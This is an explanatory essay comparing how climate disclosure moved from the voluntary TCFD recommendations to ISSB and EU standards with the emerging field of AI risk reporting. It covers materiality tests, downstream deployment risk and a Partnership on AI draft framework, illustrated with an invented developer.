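# What climate disclosure standards teach about AI risk reporting

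## What climate disclosure and AI risk reporting ask of a company

Corporate disclosure is a company's reporting of facts about itself that outsiders could not easily learn otherwise. The most familiar example is the annual accounts. Climate disclosure covers a company's greenhouse gas emissions and what climate change may do to its business. AI risk reporting is newer and covers what an AI model can do, which hazards its maker tested for, what safeguards it has and what has gone wrong so far. A disclosure standard is a common set of rules on what companies must report, how they measure it and where they publish it. Climate reporting now has an international standard, while AI risk reporting has a patchwork of company policies, voluntary frameworks and new laws.

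### Why outsiders need reports

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which wrote the international climate standard, started from the problem that outsiders cannot see information such as a steelmaker's fuel bills. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1*, a commentary on the board's general standard, records that many investors and lenders cannot make a company answer their questions directly, so they depend on what it publishes for everybody. They had asked the board for more consistent, complete, comparable and verifiable information.

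The gap is probably wider with AI, because the model outsiders want to know about may not yet be on sale. A developer, the company that trains a model, knows what data and computing power went into it, how it did on tests for dangerous abilities, and which accidents nearly happened. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments have suffered from not knowing such things. For example, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. The paper proposes reporting to make people aware of the risks, to give officials enough information to write sensible rules, and to push careless developers towards the habits of careful ones, though it does not show that reporting would have this last effect.

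Climate reports are public, but Kolt and colleagues would limit who can read AI risk reports. Governments would receive everything, including details of planned training runs. Independent experts, and other developers that submit their own reports, would receive a narrower set of facts about risks, harms and safeguards. Some of the material is commercially sensitive, and some could help an attacker.

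### What makes a report useful

A report is hard to judge without another to compare it with. The European Union has tried to define comparability in EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. EFRAG is the advisory body that drafts the standards for the European Commission. The revised version entered into force on 10 November 2026 and applies to financial years from 1 January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*.

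EFRAG defines information as comparable when a reader can compare it with the same company's earlier reports and with those of similar companies. Consistency, which means using the same methods from year to year and from company to company, helps achieve this. A carmaker that calculates its emissions from fuel invoices one year and from an industry average the next may report a fall even though nothing in the factory has changed. EFRAG's warning that comparability is not uniformity matters for AI, since making unlike things look alike in a table does not make them comparable.

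Climate reporters have the advantage of a common unit. The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) requires companies to report their emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A company multiplies the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of it causes relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide, and adds up the results. Methane's potential is about 28 over a hundred years, so ten tonnes of methane count as roughly 280 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. AI harms have no such conversion, so nobody can add a fraud, an unjust refusal of a loan and a near miss with a dangerous virus into one total.

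A useful report is also checkable. EFRAG calls information verifiable if knowledgeable and independent observers could broadly agree that it gives a faithful picture, and it tells companies to make verification easier by publishing the inputs and methods behind their estimates. Assurance is an independent check of a published report, like an audit of financial accounts. Someone assuring a carbon total can check it against fuel invoices and meter readings. To check a claim that a model gives no real help to someone planning a poisoning, an assurer would need the model, the test questions and the skill to rerun the tests. This is presumably why Kolt and colleagues want developers to hand over the code and data behind their safety evaluations along with the results.

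### Material to whom?

No company can report everything, so disclosure standards filter information by materiality. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could change a reader's decision, so what counts as material depends on who the reader is. *The materiality madness*, published by the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for reporting a company's effects on the world, raises two questions. The first is whether the relevant readers are only investors and financiers, or also employees, suppliers, customers and communities. The second is whether a company measures effects by their financial consequences for itself or by what happens to people and the environment.

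The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* repeats the board's definition of financial materiality, which is based on the decisions of existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. The climate standard covers only climate risks that could plausibly affect the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital.

Under the impact materiality test, a company must report information that concerns significant effects on people, society or the environment. EFRAG tells companies to judge a harm that has already happened by its severity, meaning how grave and widespread it is and how far it can be put right. For a harm that may happen, they weigh severity together with likelihood, but severity comes first where human rights are at stake. A company may count a safeguard in its favour only if it is already in place and can reasonably be assumed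 to work.

Suppose a chemical plant leaks solvent into a river and makes people ill in a village downstream. The country has no rule against the solvent. The villagers buy nothing from the company and cannot afford to sue it, and its lenders and customers do not know or do not care. The leak passes the impact test but fails the financial test, because the illness costs the company nothing and there is no reason to expect that it will. EFRAG allows an impact like this to be material on its own, whatever it does to the accounts. If a court later lets the villagers sue, the leak becomes financially material too. The opposite case is a flood that threatens the company's warehouse, which matters to its investors and may harm nobody else.

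GRI's *Understanding materiality can unlock accountability* (2022) explains that GRI's standards use impact materiality, the ISSB's use financial materiality, and the European standards use both, which is called double materiality. Under all three, the company makes the first judgement about what is material. EFRAG expects companies to look where serious impacts are likely, using information they can get without undue cost or effort, rather than to examine every possible impact. If a report does not mention a harm, the harm may therefore not exist, or the company may not have thought it worth mentioning.

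The choice of test matters most for very large and unlikely harms, the kind many people worry about with AI. If a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $10 billion. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $100 million, a hundredth of the expected damage. An investor might still want to know about the risk, but the financial test would count only a small part of it.

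### Emissions in three scopes

Companies that report on climate sort their emissions by who controls the source. The ISSB uses three classes from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an older accounting standard. A carmaker, for example, has emissions in all three.

Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as the gas a carmaker burns to heat its paint shop. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy the company buys, such as those from the power station that supplies electricity for the carmaker's robots. Scope 3 covers the other indirect emissions in the company's value chain, in fifteen categories that include purchased goods such as steel, employees' commuting and the scrapping of old cars. Another category is the use of sold products, which for a carmaker means the petrol its customers burn.

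Emissions from the use of a company's products are easy to underestimate. A petrol car that emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and lasts 200,000 kilometres produces 30 tonnes in its lifetime. A company that sells a million such cars in a year therefore has 30 million tonnes to report, all from cars its customers drive. The most disputed question in climate disclosure is whether companies should have to report these emissions.

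### From the developer to the person harmed

An AI model also involves several parties. The developer trains the model. An application builder, or downstream developer, turns it into a product, such as a program that summarises patients' records. A deployer is a company or person that puts the model to use, in this case a hospital. The user is a nurse who reads the summary, and the patient may never learn that a model was involved. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a developer runs its own chatbot.

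Downstream deployment risk is the chance of harm from a model after release, through the products, customers and users it reaches. The harm may come from an accident, as when a model's summary omits a patient's allergy and a nurse who trusts it gives the patient the wrong drug. It may also come from misuse, as when a gang uses a model to write thousands of convincing letters to pensioners in the name of their bank. In both cases the developer took no part in the event and may not know it happened. Harm from a model that the developer uses only inside its own company is separate, and closer to Scope 1 than to Scope 3.

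The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each risk-management task to whoever in the supply chain has the information or the ability to act on it, or has much more of either than the others. By that rule, the developer tells downstream builders and deployers about risk factors, known limits and past incidents, including near misses, and they report what they see back to the developer.

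How much a developer can see of its model's use depends on how it releases the model. Kolt and colleagues note that some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offered access only through an interface, while others, such as Meta, published the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. The developer or its cloud supplier runs the systems that handle interface requests, so one of them could in principle monitor those requests. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it.

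### Where developers report AI risk now

Information about AI risk currently reaches outsiders through four main kinds of document.

| Document | What it contains | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | The company's accounts and the risks to its business, which may include risks from AI | Investors, lenders, financial regulators |
| System card | How the developer trained and tested a particular model, its abilities and limits, and its safeguards | Customers, researchers, journalists, governments |
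| Safety framework | Which dangers the developer tests for and what it does when a model passes a threshold | Governments, researchers, other developers |
| Incident report | A specific harmful or dangerous event, with its cause and the response | The government agency that receives it, and sometimes the public |

Only the annual report has a long tradition of outside audit, and it applies the financial test. The other documents come closer to the impact test, since a system card is mainly meant to describe what a model might do to other people, but developers have much more freedom over what goes into them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, held more than 2,000 when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. It left out near misses, which engineers often learn the most from.

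Some reporting never becomes public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers the models that developers run inside their own companies, often to speed up AI research. It lists what a developer should disclose about such a model's capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weighs the benefits of each disclosure against the risks. Some of this information could go into public system cards, and some into the private periodic reports that developers owe under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two companies could therefore disclose the same amount to regulators but very different amounts to the public.

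### The question

Climate reporting became standardized in under ten years. A task force (the TCFD) published voluntary recommendations in 2017, and the ISSB issued an international standard in June 2023. People who want better AI reporting often cite this history but disagree about what it shows. Some conclude that AI also needs a standard written for investors. Others want reports written for governments and the public, because they think the harms that matter most fall on people who own no shares. Some lawyers and officials see no need for a new standard, since existing law already punishes companies that mislead, and some critics doubt that disclosure changes much. These groups disagree partly about how well climate disclosure has worked, and partly about whether an AI developer can be asked to account for its customers' conduct as a carmaker accounts for emissions from the petrol its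 customers burn.

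## How climate disclosure went from voluntary advice to binding standards

### The task force and its eleven disclosures

The move from voluntary advice to law began in April 2015, when the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB is an international body that brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for threats to the financial system. Climate change could become such a threat if lenders and investors misjudge its effects. A bank might lend too cheaply to a hotel chain whose beaches are eroding, or a pension fund might pay too much for shares in a coal miner that a carbon tax would ruin. If many lenders and investors discover such mistakes at the same time, prices can fall suddenly.

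In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), chaired by Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company Bloomberg L.P. Its members came from banks, insurers, pension funds, large companies and accounting firms, so the people drafting the advice would themselves write climate disclosures or rely on them. The recommendations were voluntary because neither the task force nor the FSB could require companies to report.

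The task force published its final recommendations in June 2017. It grouped eleven disclosures under four headings, which it called pillars.

| Pillar | What a company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees climate risks and opportunities; what part managers play in assessing and managing them |
| Strategy | The risks and opportunities it sees over the short, medium and long term; their effect on its business and financial planning; how well its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less |
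| Risk management | How it identifies and assesses climate risks; how it manages them; how this fits into its overall risk management |
| Metrics and targets | The measures it uses; its Scope 1 and 2 emissions and, if appropriate, Scope 3; its targets and its progress towards them |

Suppose a brewer buys its barley from a dry region. Under governance, it would explain which directors deal with climate risk. Under strategy, it would explain that drought threatens the harvest and estimate the costs in a warmer world. Under risk management, it would describe how it monitors water supplies, and under metrics and targets, it would report its water use and emissions. Most of this is description, and only the last pillar depends heavily on measurement.

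The design is general enough to use for other subjects. A later task force applied it to nature-related risks. Another, the Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures, released a draft framework in May 2026 that covers governance, strategy and risk management for issues such as wages and human rights, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

### Take-up without compulsion

The task force checked what companies published against its eleven recommended disclosures and issued six progress reports, the last on 12 October 2023 (TCFD, *FSB Publishes Annual Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures*, 2023). By then, 97 of the world's 100 largest companies had declared support for the recommendations, reported in line with them, or both (Regulation Tomorrow, *TCFD 2023 status report*, 2023).

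Declaring support takes almost no effort, and the figures for what companies disclosed are much lower. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 TCFD Status Report* (2023) reports that 58% of companies made at least five of the eleven disclosures for financial year 2022, up from 18% for 2020, but only 4% made all eleven. Manifest's *TCFD Climate Disclosures* (2023) puts the average at 5.3 disclosures per company, up from 3.2 two years earlier.

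The share of companies reporting their climate risks and opportunities rose 26 percentage points in two years, the largest increase, followed by board oversight (25 points) and climate targets (24 points). Some of these disclosures are easy to write. A company can describe its board's climate committee in a paragraph, but it needs modelling to work out how its strategy would fare in a much warmer world. The task force listed disclosure of how strategies would fare among the areas where the ISSB or other bodies should keep pressing companies to improve.

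The task force also found that companies depend on one another's reports. A fund manager can describe the climate risk in its portfolio only if the companies in the portfolio have described theirs. In a 2022 survey, fund managers and the institutions whose money they manage, such as pension funds, said their main difficulty was poor information from the companies they invest in. Among fund managers, 62% cited public companies, and among the institutions, 84% cited private investments. This is a reason to make reporting compulsory, because each report becomes more useful as more companies publish one. A hospital software firm that builds on another company's AI model has the same difficulty describing the risks of its own product.

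Some of the rise was probably not voluntary. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets, introduced rules based on the TCFD's recommendations in 2021, and other governments were writing their own by 2023. Most of them wanted the information in annual reports or financial filings. Even with these rules, 96% of companies still did not meet all of the TCFD's recommendations five years after it published them.

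### One board in place of several

The TCFD was only one of the bodies advising companies on what to report. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) had metrics for each industry, the Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) had its own guidance, and GRI had its own standards. The Integrated Reporting Framework encouraged companies to connect their finances with the people and natural resources they depend on. People in the field called this the "alphabet soup". An investor comparing two steelmakers might find that they had followed different guidance and published few figures in common.

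The IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation that already ran the most widely used accounting standards, set out to merge the voluntary disclosure frameworks. More than 140 jurisdictions require its accounting standards, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and a board of public authorities monitors its trustees. It launched the ISSB in November 2021 at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow (ESG Today, *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards*). According to the Foundation's account of the merger, it absorbed the CDSB in 2022, and the ISSB now looks after the SASB standards and shares responsibility for the Integrated Reporting Framework with the Foundation's accounting board.

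These bodies probably merged fairly easily because they all wrote mainly for investors. GRI, which writes for everybody a company affects, stayed separate. It signed an agreement with the ISSB in 2022 to coordinate their work, and in May 2026 they announced they would look for disclosures their standards could share, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). The climate world therefore reached a single international standard for investors but not for all readers.

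The ISSB published drafts in 2022 and two final standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers sustainability risks and opportunities in general and requires companies to consider the SASB standards for topics other than climate. IFRS S2 covers climate and includes all of the TCFD's pillars and disclosures, so a company that applies the ISSB's standards also meets the TCFD's recommendations.

The ISSB made three main additions to what the TCFD had asked for. Companies must report metrics specific to their industry. Those with a net emissions target must disclose how far they plan to rely on carbon credits, certificates for emissions that somebody else has avoided or absorbed. An airline aiming for net zero by 2050, for example, would have to explain how much of that target depends on paying others to plant trees. Banks, insurers and asset managers must give more detail on their financed emissions,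 meaning the emissions of the companies they lend to or invest in. A bank that lends to cement works may finance far more emissions than its offices produce.

The ISSB standards differed from the TCFD recommendations more in status than in content. The TCFD had offered advice, whereas the ISSB wrote requirements that a regulator could put into law and an assurer could check. The ISSB cannot impose these requirements, so they bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets in about 130 jurisdictions, endorsed the standards in 2023 and called on its members to use them.

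With the standards published, the FSB declared the TCFD's work complete in July 2023. Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures* (2023) reports that the task force was to disband when it released its October report. The FSB handed monitoring of companies' progress to the IFRS Foundation from 2024, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation to assume TCFD monitoring duties* (2023).

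### What counts as adopting the standard

Published counts of the jurisdictions using the ISSB's standards differ by almost a factor of two. The counts cover jurisdictions rather than countries because places such as Hong Kong make their own rules. The IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2026), from a meeting of regulators on 1 July, puts the number adopting or using the standards at more than 45. On 22 July, S&P Global counted 35 that had adopted them for voluntary or compulsory use and 11 more that planned to. Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026) lists only 24 that had adopted them by 1 July, not counting the EU, which has its own standards. According to the dates in Deloitte's table, compulsory reporting had begun in 16 of the 24.

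Most of the gap comes from what each organisation counts as adoption. Deloitte has a separate category for places that have issued local versions but haven't completed the rules on who must use them, including Canada, China, Hong Kong and Indonesia. The IFRS Foundation's total has also included places that have only announced a direction. When it counted 36 jurisdictions in June 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) published full profiles of the 17 that had made final decisions. Fourteen of those aimed to adopt both standards in full, two only the climate requirements and one only part of the standards. It also described 16 that were still deciding, including one that was only considering whether to let companies use the standards.

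However, jurisdictions have been turning their plans into decisions. S&P Global (2025) counted 17 adopters and 19 jurisdictions with plans in September 2025. Ten months later, the number of adopters had doubled, while the combined total had risen by little more than a quarter. At a conference in Beijing in May 2026, ISSB chair Emmanuel Faber said that he expected the total to pass 50 in 2027 and that the jurisdictions involved accounted for 60% of the world's GDP (Faber, 2026).

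That share of GDP can overstate the standards' reach, because adoption rarely covers a whole economy. Umesh (2026), in *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA*, reports a figure from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants that Asia-Pacific adopters account for about 47% of global GDP. The figure includes mainland China, but Deloitte lists the start date and scope of China's rules as unknown.

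Countries with firm rules apply them to different companies. Japan's rules cover companies on the main market of the Tokyo Stock Exchange with an average value of at least 1 trillion yen. Bangladesh's cover banks and finance companies, and Bolivia's cover every entity engaged in economic activity. Peru requires reports from larger companies that no local regulator supervises, but not yet from listed companies, banks and insurers, which is odd for a standard meant to serve investors.

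The content of the standards also varies by country. Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore adopted them unchanged, according to TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026), while Australia removed the references to industry-specific climate metrics. China departed furthest from the ISSB's approach by choosing double materiality, which the EU also uses.

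Requirements for independent checking also vary. Seventeen of Deloitte's 24 adopters require assurance or have set a date for it, and the other seven have not proposed it. Most start with limited assurance, in which the checker does enough work to say that it found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. Reasonable assurance is closer to a financial audit, because the checker gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion. Australia, Mexico, Nigeria and others plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance later.

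These differences put at risk the comparability that a single standard was meant to provide. In July 2026 the regulators who advise the ISSB discussed "passporting", under which a jurisdiction would let a foreign company satisfy local rules with a report that follows the ISSB's original text. A Mexican company listed in Hong Kong, for example, might then need one report instead of two. Adoption is also weak evidence of how companies use the information. The accountants' association found that many companies in the region still treat sustainability reporting mainly as a compliance exercise.

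### Where governments have pulled back

The European Union went further than the ISSB but has since made the largest cut in the number of companies covered. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which apply both the financial and the impact tests of materiality. In 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the burden on companies, and that December EU legislators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The changes took effect on 18 March 2026. A machine maker with 600 employees and €100 million in turnover would have had to report under the original directive but is now exempt.

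According to Ballotpedia, the changes removed more than 80% of companies from the reporting requirement. Legislators also dropped the option of later moving from limited to reasonable assurance. Some of the largest companies had already started reporting, and they must continue for financial years 2025 and 2026 unless their country exempts those below the new thresholds. The Commission adopted simpler versions of the standards in July 2026.

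The EU kept the impact test throughout, and it narrowed the set of companies that must report far more than it changed the intended audience. In April 2026 EU officials suggested bringing the standards closer to the ISSB's so that one report could satisfy both, provided that information about a company's effects on the world did not obscure the information for investors. The French employers' federation, the French Banking Federation and others objected that financially material topics would get more weight than the rest. TriplePundit reports that the officials dropped the idea within weeks.

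No company ever reported under the United States' federal climate disclosure rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed the rule in 2022 and adopted it on 6 March 2024. It would have required public companies to disclose material climate risks and what they were doing about them, and some large companies to also disclose their Scope 1 and 2 emissions if material.

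Industry groups and Republican state attorneys general sued because they thought the SEC had gone too far, and environmental groups sued because they thought it had not gone far enough. Harvard EELP's *Eighth Circuit Says SEC Must Defend or Revise Climate Risk Disclosure Rule* (2025) describes what happened next. One appeals court paused the rule on 15 March 2024, nine days after its adoption. A lottery sent the combined cases to another court, the Eighth Circuit, and in April the SEC itself suspended the rule until the judges decided.

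The SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. In March 2025 the SEC, under the Trump administration, stopped defending the rule in court but did not move to repeal it. In July it asked the Eighth Circuit to rule anyway. A judgment that the SEC lacked the power to make such rules would have bound later administrations, which a repeal would not. The court refused in September 2025 and told the SEC either to defend the rule or to reconsider it through public notice and comment.

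The SEC proposed to rescind the rule on 29 May 2026, arguing among other things that it had never had the authority to adopt it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, expected a final rescission after the comment period closed on 3 August, and noted that investors and campaign groups could also challenge it in court. The SEC appears not to have finalized the rescission by early December 2026. Companies that do business in California may still have duties under state law. One statute requires large companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 10 November 2026. A court has put another, on climate-related financial risk, on hold.

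American opposition has reached the international standard too. ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB* reports that in 2025 the SEC warned the IFRS Foundation over its support for the ISSB, saying it might reconsider letting foreign companies file accounts under the Foundation's accounting rules. The Foundation answered that it runs and funds the ISSB and its accounting board separately. The Foundation's long accounting record had given the ISSB credibility, but the connection also let opponents of the ISSB threaten the use of the accounting rules in the US.

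The British retreat is narrower. Since 2021 the FCA has required asset managers to produce detailed climate reports for individual investment products, following the TCFD's recommendations. In 2025 the FCA reviewed these reports and found that they were expensive for firms to produce and that ordinary investors found them too long and complicated to use. On 5 June 2026 it proposed replacing the requirements with simpler, more flexible rules, which it expected to save firms about £20 million a year. But the FCA has also decided that listed companies must report under the British version of the ISSB's standards on a comply-or-explain basis, which means that a company must either follow the standard or explain publicly why it has not. Reporting on direct emissions is due from 2028.

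The fund reports did not work for their readers. A pension fund's analysts may want a scenario analysis for every product, while a person choosing a savings plan may want only a page. Regulators could easily make the same mistake with AI by expecting one technical document to serve both a government evaluator and a hospital manager.

In June 2026 Brazil also moved to comply or explain, after planning to make reports compulsory for listed companies. A company that chooses to report must still do so for three years in a row and obtain reasonable assurance, and the central bank still requires reports from larger financial institutions. South Korea instead widened its requirement. In July 2026 its government lowered the asset threshold for companies that must report from 2028, from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion, citing the effect of the conflict in the Middle East on energy prices. New Zealand,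 which has had its own climate standard since 2023, proposed to replace it with one based on IFRS S2 so that investors could compare its companies with Australian ones.

### Why the standard spread

Governments have been cutting back on sustainability reporting and adopting the ISSB's standards in the same years, and the two may be connected. TriplePundit, a business publication, argues that confusion in the EU and the reversal in the United States left companies looking for something stable, and that governments could adopt the ISSB's standards without seeming to side with Washington or Brussels. This explanation is plausible but untested. Three other conditions also seem to have helped, but it is hard to tell from a single case how much each mattered.

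Climate disclosure became binding partly because of who sponsored it. The FSB created the TCFD, and IOSCO endorsed the ISSB's standards, so climate reporting reached finance ministries and market regulators through bodies they already belonged to. Listed companies were also already filing annual reports that regulators supervised, and the new disclosures could go in those reports. An environment ministry with the same eleven disclosures would have had to build much of this system itself.

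Backing from a financial authority does not guarantee that a standard becomes binding, however. The SEC supervises the largest stock market in the world, but lawsuits and a change of leadership kept its climate disclosure rule from taking effect. The source of funding also matters. The ISSB's initial funding ends in 2026, and the IFRS Foundation wants those that use the standards to fund the board after that, so broad adoption is a financial need as well as a goal.

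Climate reporters also started with a unit of measurement. Long before 2015, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol had given companies a way to count emissions in tonnes, which the TCFD and ISSB could build on. Even so, the ISSB voted in September 2025 to let companies use other methods where their jurisdiction requires them. AI developers have no common unit for harm, but they could follow some of the TCFD's recommendations without one. For example, a developer could describe which directors oversee the risks of its models and how it identifies those risks.

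Introducing disclosure in stages also helped, because it gave companies time to build their systems and accountants time to learn how to check them. Companies had six years of voluntary practice between the TCFD's recommendations and the ISSB's standards, and the ISSB then gave them extra time for some disclosures in their first year, including Scope 3. Regulators added their own stages. Hong Kong began in 2025 by asking companies on its main market to comply or explain, made climate reports compulsory for the largest in 2026, and plans to extend the rules to other sustainability topics in 2028 and require assurance in 2030.

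This approach is slow. Nigeria will require its first reports for 2028 and assurance from 2032, fifteen years after the TCFD finished its recommendations. A steelmaker's emissions do not change much in kind over fifteen years, so the delay does less harm than it would with AI, where developers release new models several times a year.

The ISSB is now considering changes to six of the SASB standards for technology and communications companies. In July 2026 its staff recommended going ahead, according to S&P Global, citing the spread of AI, new rules on data and the industry's need for energy, water and critical minerals. They thought investors would want the sector given priority because it makes up more than a third of the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world.

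## The view that AI needs an investor standard like the TCFD

People who hold this view want companies to disclose AI risk in their reports to investors, as they came to do with climate risk. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, point out that 61% of venture capital went to AI in 2025, yet investors have no common language, disclosure framework or set of indicators for comparing how companies handle AI's risks. In one survey of investors in private funds, 75% of the institutions that answered saw AI as a material risk, but only 19% felt equipped to manage it, according to RFK Human Rights' *Responsible Data and AI Investment in Private Markets LP Summit*. Fund managers made a similar complaint to the TCFD about climate information in 2022.

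### Advice from people who built climate finance

In March 2026, Great Circle Capital Advisors, a consultancy on climate finance and responsible technology, published the white paper *From Carbon to Code* with the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. The consultancy interviewed dozens of people who had built the TCFD, SASB and two large investor coalitions on climate. Its founder, Dan Firger, summarises the results in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*.

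On AI, Firger advises working through financial regulators rather than technology ministries. He says the TCFD's "genius" was its sponsorship by the Financial Stability Board. He sees a similar opening in the SEC's 2026 examination priorities, which guide the agency's inspectors and now treat AI as a core operational risk.

Firger also wants the case for AI reporting to stay close to financial materiality. He blames the backlash against sustainable investing partly on "mission creep", the drift of climate frameworks from investors' concerns into wider social and political ones. A fund manager with no interest in AI ethics may still want to know about a lawsuit that could halve a company's profits. Focusing on financial materiality makes political sense, but the climate record only partly supports it. The SEC limited its climate rule to material information, and the rule still never took effect.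 The European Union cut the number of companies covered but kept its impact test.

A contributor to *AI and sustainable finance*, from the British sustainable investment association UKSIF, urges investors to take a broader view by considering how companies apply AI and how it affects society, using double as well as single materiality.

The white paper's other two lessons are in tension. Firger warns against overlapping initiatives, which confused climate investors. He also tells investors not to wait for an "AI TCFD" but to start now with "good enough" definitions, workable measurements and evidence-based risk assessments. Climate finance had decades of such groundwork before its big frameworks, and AI moves too fast for that. Investors have already started. Abrams, of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, lists questions to ask companies about their human rights checks,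 energy and water use, safeguards and suppliers, and points to a framework from the British pension manager Railpen. If every network writes its own questionnaire while it waits for a common standard, AI reporting will soon have the same overlap that confused climate investors.

Firger notes that AI, besides lacking a common unit, has developers, deployers and users spread across every industry, while climate investors could concentrate on a fairly small group of fossil fuel companies and their suppliers.

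### The Partnership on AI's draft

The fullest attempt at TCFD-style advice for AI is *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that Partnership on AI published for testing in July. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The draft recommends ten disclosures, one fewer than the TCFD did, under nearly the same four pillars. The third pillar, which the TCFD called risk management, also covers opportunities and effects on the world.

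*Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* explains that Partnership on AI has not written a new standard because it thinks companies need guidance on applying the ones they already use. None of the European, ISSB, SASB or GRI standards has a topic for AI, but the European, ISSB and GRI standards still require companies to report AI information if it is material. For example, a bank that would lose heavily if its lending model failed should already be telling its investors so.

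On governance, Partnership on AI asks what the board knows about AI, what reports it receives and whether it approves the results of risk assessments. It also asks which managers are responsible for which risks, and whether their performance reviews reflect the outcomes of the company's AI. It warns against long descriptions of committees, which few readers find useful.

The strategy pillar reaches furthest downstream. A company should explain how AI changes its business and finances, how its AI strategy affects people, society and the environment, and what affected groups think. Partnership on AI suggests that it say where in the value chain the risks concentrate, including among its customers and their users. The company should also consider whether it or its customers use AI for high-risk purposes, what percentage of revenue comes from them, and whether it refuses any legal sales. High-risk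 purposes include defence, hiring, policing, border control, education, and mental health advice or companionship. Another question is who pays when something goes wrong, since contracts can move liability from a developer to its customers or back.

**Impact, risk and opportunity management.** The company describes how it finds and ranks problems, and what would lead it to report one to the board or the public. It ranks harms by severity, much as the European standards do. It should say which risks it can reduce itself, which need action by customers, suppliers or governments, and what influence it has over those groups.

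On metrics and targets, Partnership on AI concedes that measures of AI's effects are at an early stage and that many effects are hard to quantify. It suggests candidates such as incident reports, audit results and effects on jobs, and leaves the choice to each company.

Partnership on AI tells companies to use whichever definition of materiality their jurisdiction or reporting standard prescribes. It treats the financial and impact tests as connected, because a company's income depends in the long run on its relations with people and nature. For example, residents' complaints about data centres now limit how fast AI companies can grow. Ellmen (2026), in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*, reports that more than 500 American municipalities have blocked or curbed new data centres and that New York State has paused their development for a year. SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible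 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Canadian shareholder group, also treats responsible AI as a material issue for investors. But many harms never affect the income of the company that caused them, and whether those harms are published depends on which test the company uses.

Merrow is an invented developer that earns $400 million a year by selling other businesses access to its language model. Most of its customers are shops that use the model to answer shoppers' questions. Some are recruitment firms that use it to screen job applicants, and one runs a companionship app. If Merrow followed the draft in full, it might publish something like this.

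| Pillar | What Merrow might publish |
|---|---|
| Governance | The board's risk committee reads a summary of incidents every quarter and signed off this year's risk assessment. The head of products loses part of a bonus if Merrow misses its safety targets. |
| Strategy | A quarter of revenue comes from high-risk uses: 15% from recruitment and 10% from the companionship app. Merrow does not sell to border agencies, though the law allows it. Its contracts make recruiters liable for their hiring decisions. |
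| Impact, risk and opportunity management | Recruiters must tell Merrow about any discrimination complaint within ten days. Merrow can suspend a customer but cannot see why a recruiter turned down a particular person. Three complaints about one customer go to the board. |
| Metrics and targets | Customers reported 14 incidents, up from 9 last year. An outside audit estimates that the model wrongly screened out 1% of the 2 million applicants it assessed. Merrow aims to halve that rate next year. |

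The audit figure amounts to 20,000 people. Few of them will learn why they heard nothing back, so few will sue, and Merrow's contracts pass most of the claims to the recruiters. If Merrow reported only to investors, it could reasonably judge the figure immaterial and leave it out. Under the European standards, it would probably have to publish the figure. Either report would be consistent with the Partnership on AI's draft.

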